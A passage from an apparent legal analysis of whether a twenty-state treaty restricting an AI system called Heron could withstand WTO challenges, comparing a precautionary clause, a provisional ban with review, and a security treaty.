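Suppose a new government in one of the twenty states wants to give its companies access to Heron and complains to the WTO about another member's ban. Its case would be weaker than Maravia's. The government's own scientists helped write the assessment, so it would struggle to call the ban baseless. It would also have accepted the AI agreement after the WTO agreements, and under the Vienna Convention the later of two treaties normally prevails between countries that belong to both.

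Consent might not prevent the complaint, because WTO panels enforce only the WTO agreements. In a 2015 case, Peru argued that Guatemala had accepted Peru's farm import duties in a free trade agreement that had not yet come into force. The Appellate Body let Guatemala's complaint proceed, holding that a government must make it clear if it is giving up its right to bring a case. The AI agreement should therefore contain an express promise not to challenge the ban at the WTO and its own procedure for settling disputes between members.

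The unhappy government could still leave the AI agreement and then complain as a non-party. A long notice period for withdrawal would delay this but not prevent it.

A WTO waiver would protect the ban even from challenges by countries outside the agreement. In 2003 WTO members waived their rules for governments that refuse to trade rough diamonds with countries outside a scheme against conflict diamonds. Formally, three quarters of the members must approve a waiver, but in practice they decide by consensus, so Maravia could probably block one.

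### Three designs compared

The twenty states could write their agreement in at least three ways. They could copy the Rio formula into an operative article and add nothing else. They could adopt a provisional ban, with a duty to assess the risk, look for better evidence and review the limit. Or they could write a security treaty, with inspections and an express statement that uncontrolled training threatens their security.

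| Question | Bare Rio-style clause | Provisional ban with assessment and review | Security treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why may states act? | Lack of full certainty is no reason for delay | An assessment finds a plausible route to serious harm but cannot estimate its probability | Uncontrolled training threatens members' security |
| What record would they have? | Whatever each state chooses to collect | A shared assessment, a research plan and dated reviews | Inspection and intelligence reports, some of them secret |
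| What is an outsider's best argument? | Nothing explains why the ban or the limit is necessary | Testing each model would achieve as much | There is no war or emergency |
| How strong is a complaint by a member? (inference) | Fairly strong, because the clause does not define what the member accepted | Weak, because its own scientists approved the assessment | Weakest, if members have also given up WTO claims |
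| Who would win against an outsider? (inference) | Probably the outsider | Uncertain, with the states stronger on robots than on online services | Probably the outsider in peacetime, but the states if the Security Council had ordered the limit |

The table understates one drawback of the security treaty. If a panel found no emergency, the twenty states would have to defend the ban under the ordinary rules, and they might be unwilling to disclose their best evidence. They could reduce this risk by also writing a public assessment. The TBT Agreement accepts national security as a legitimate objective even in peacetime, so the assessment could support a security argument about the robots without relying on the security exception.

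The provisional design has a different drawback, because its members must be willing to change the limit. A ban that lasts "until agreed safety evidence exists" has no end date, and a few members could keep it in place by never agreeing. The twenty states would have a better defence if they published in advance which test results would lead them to raise the limit and which to lower it.
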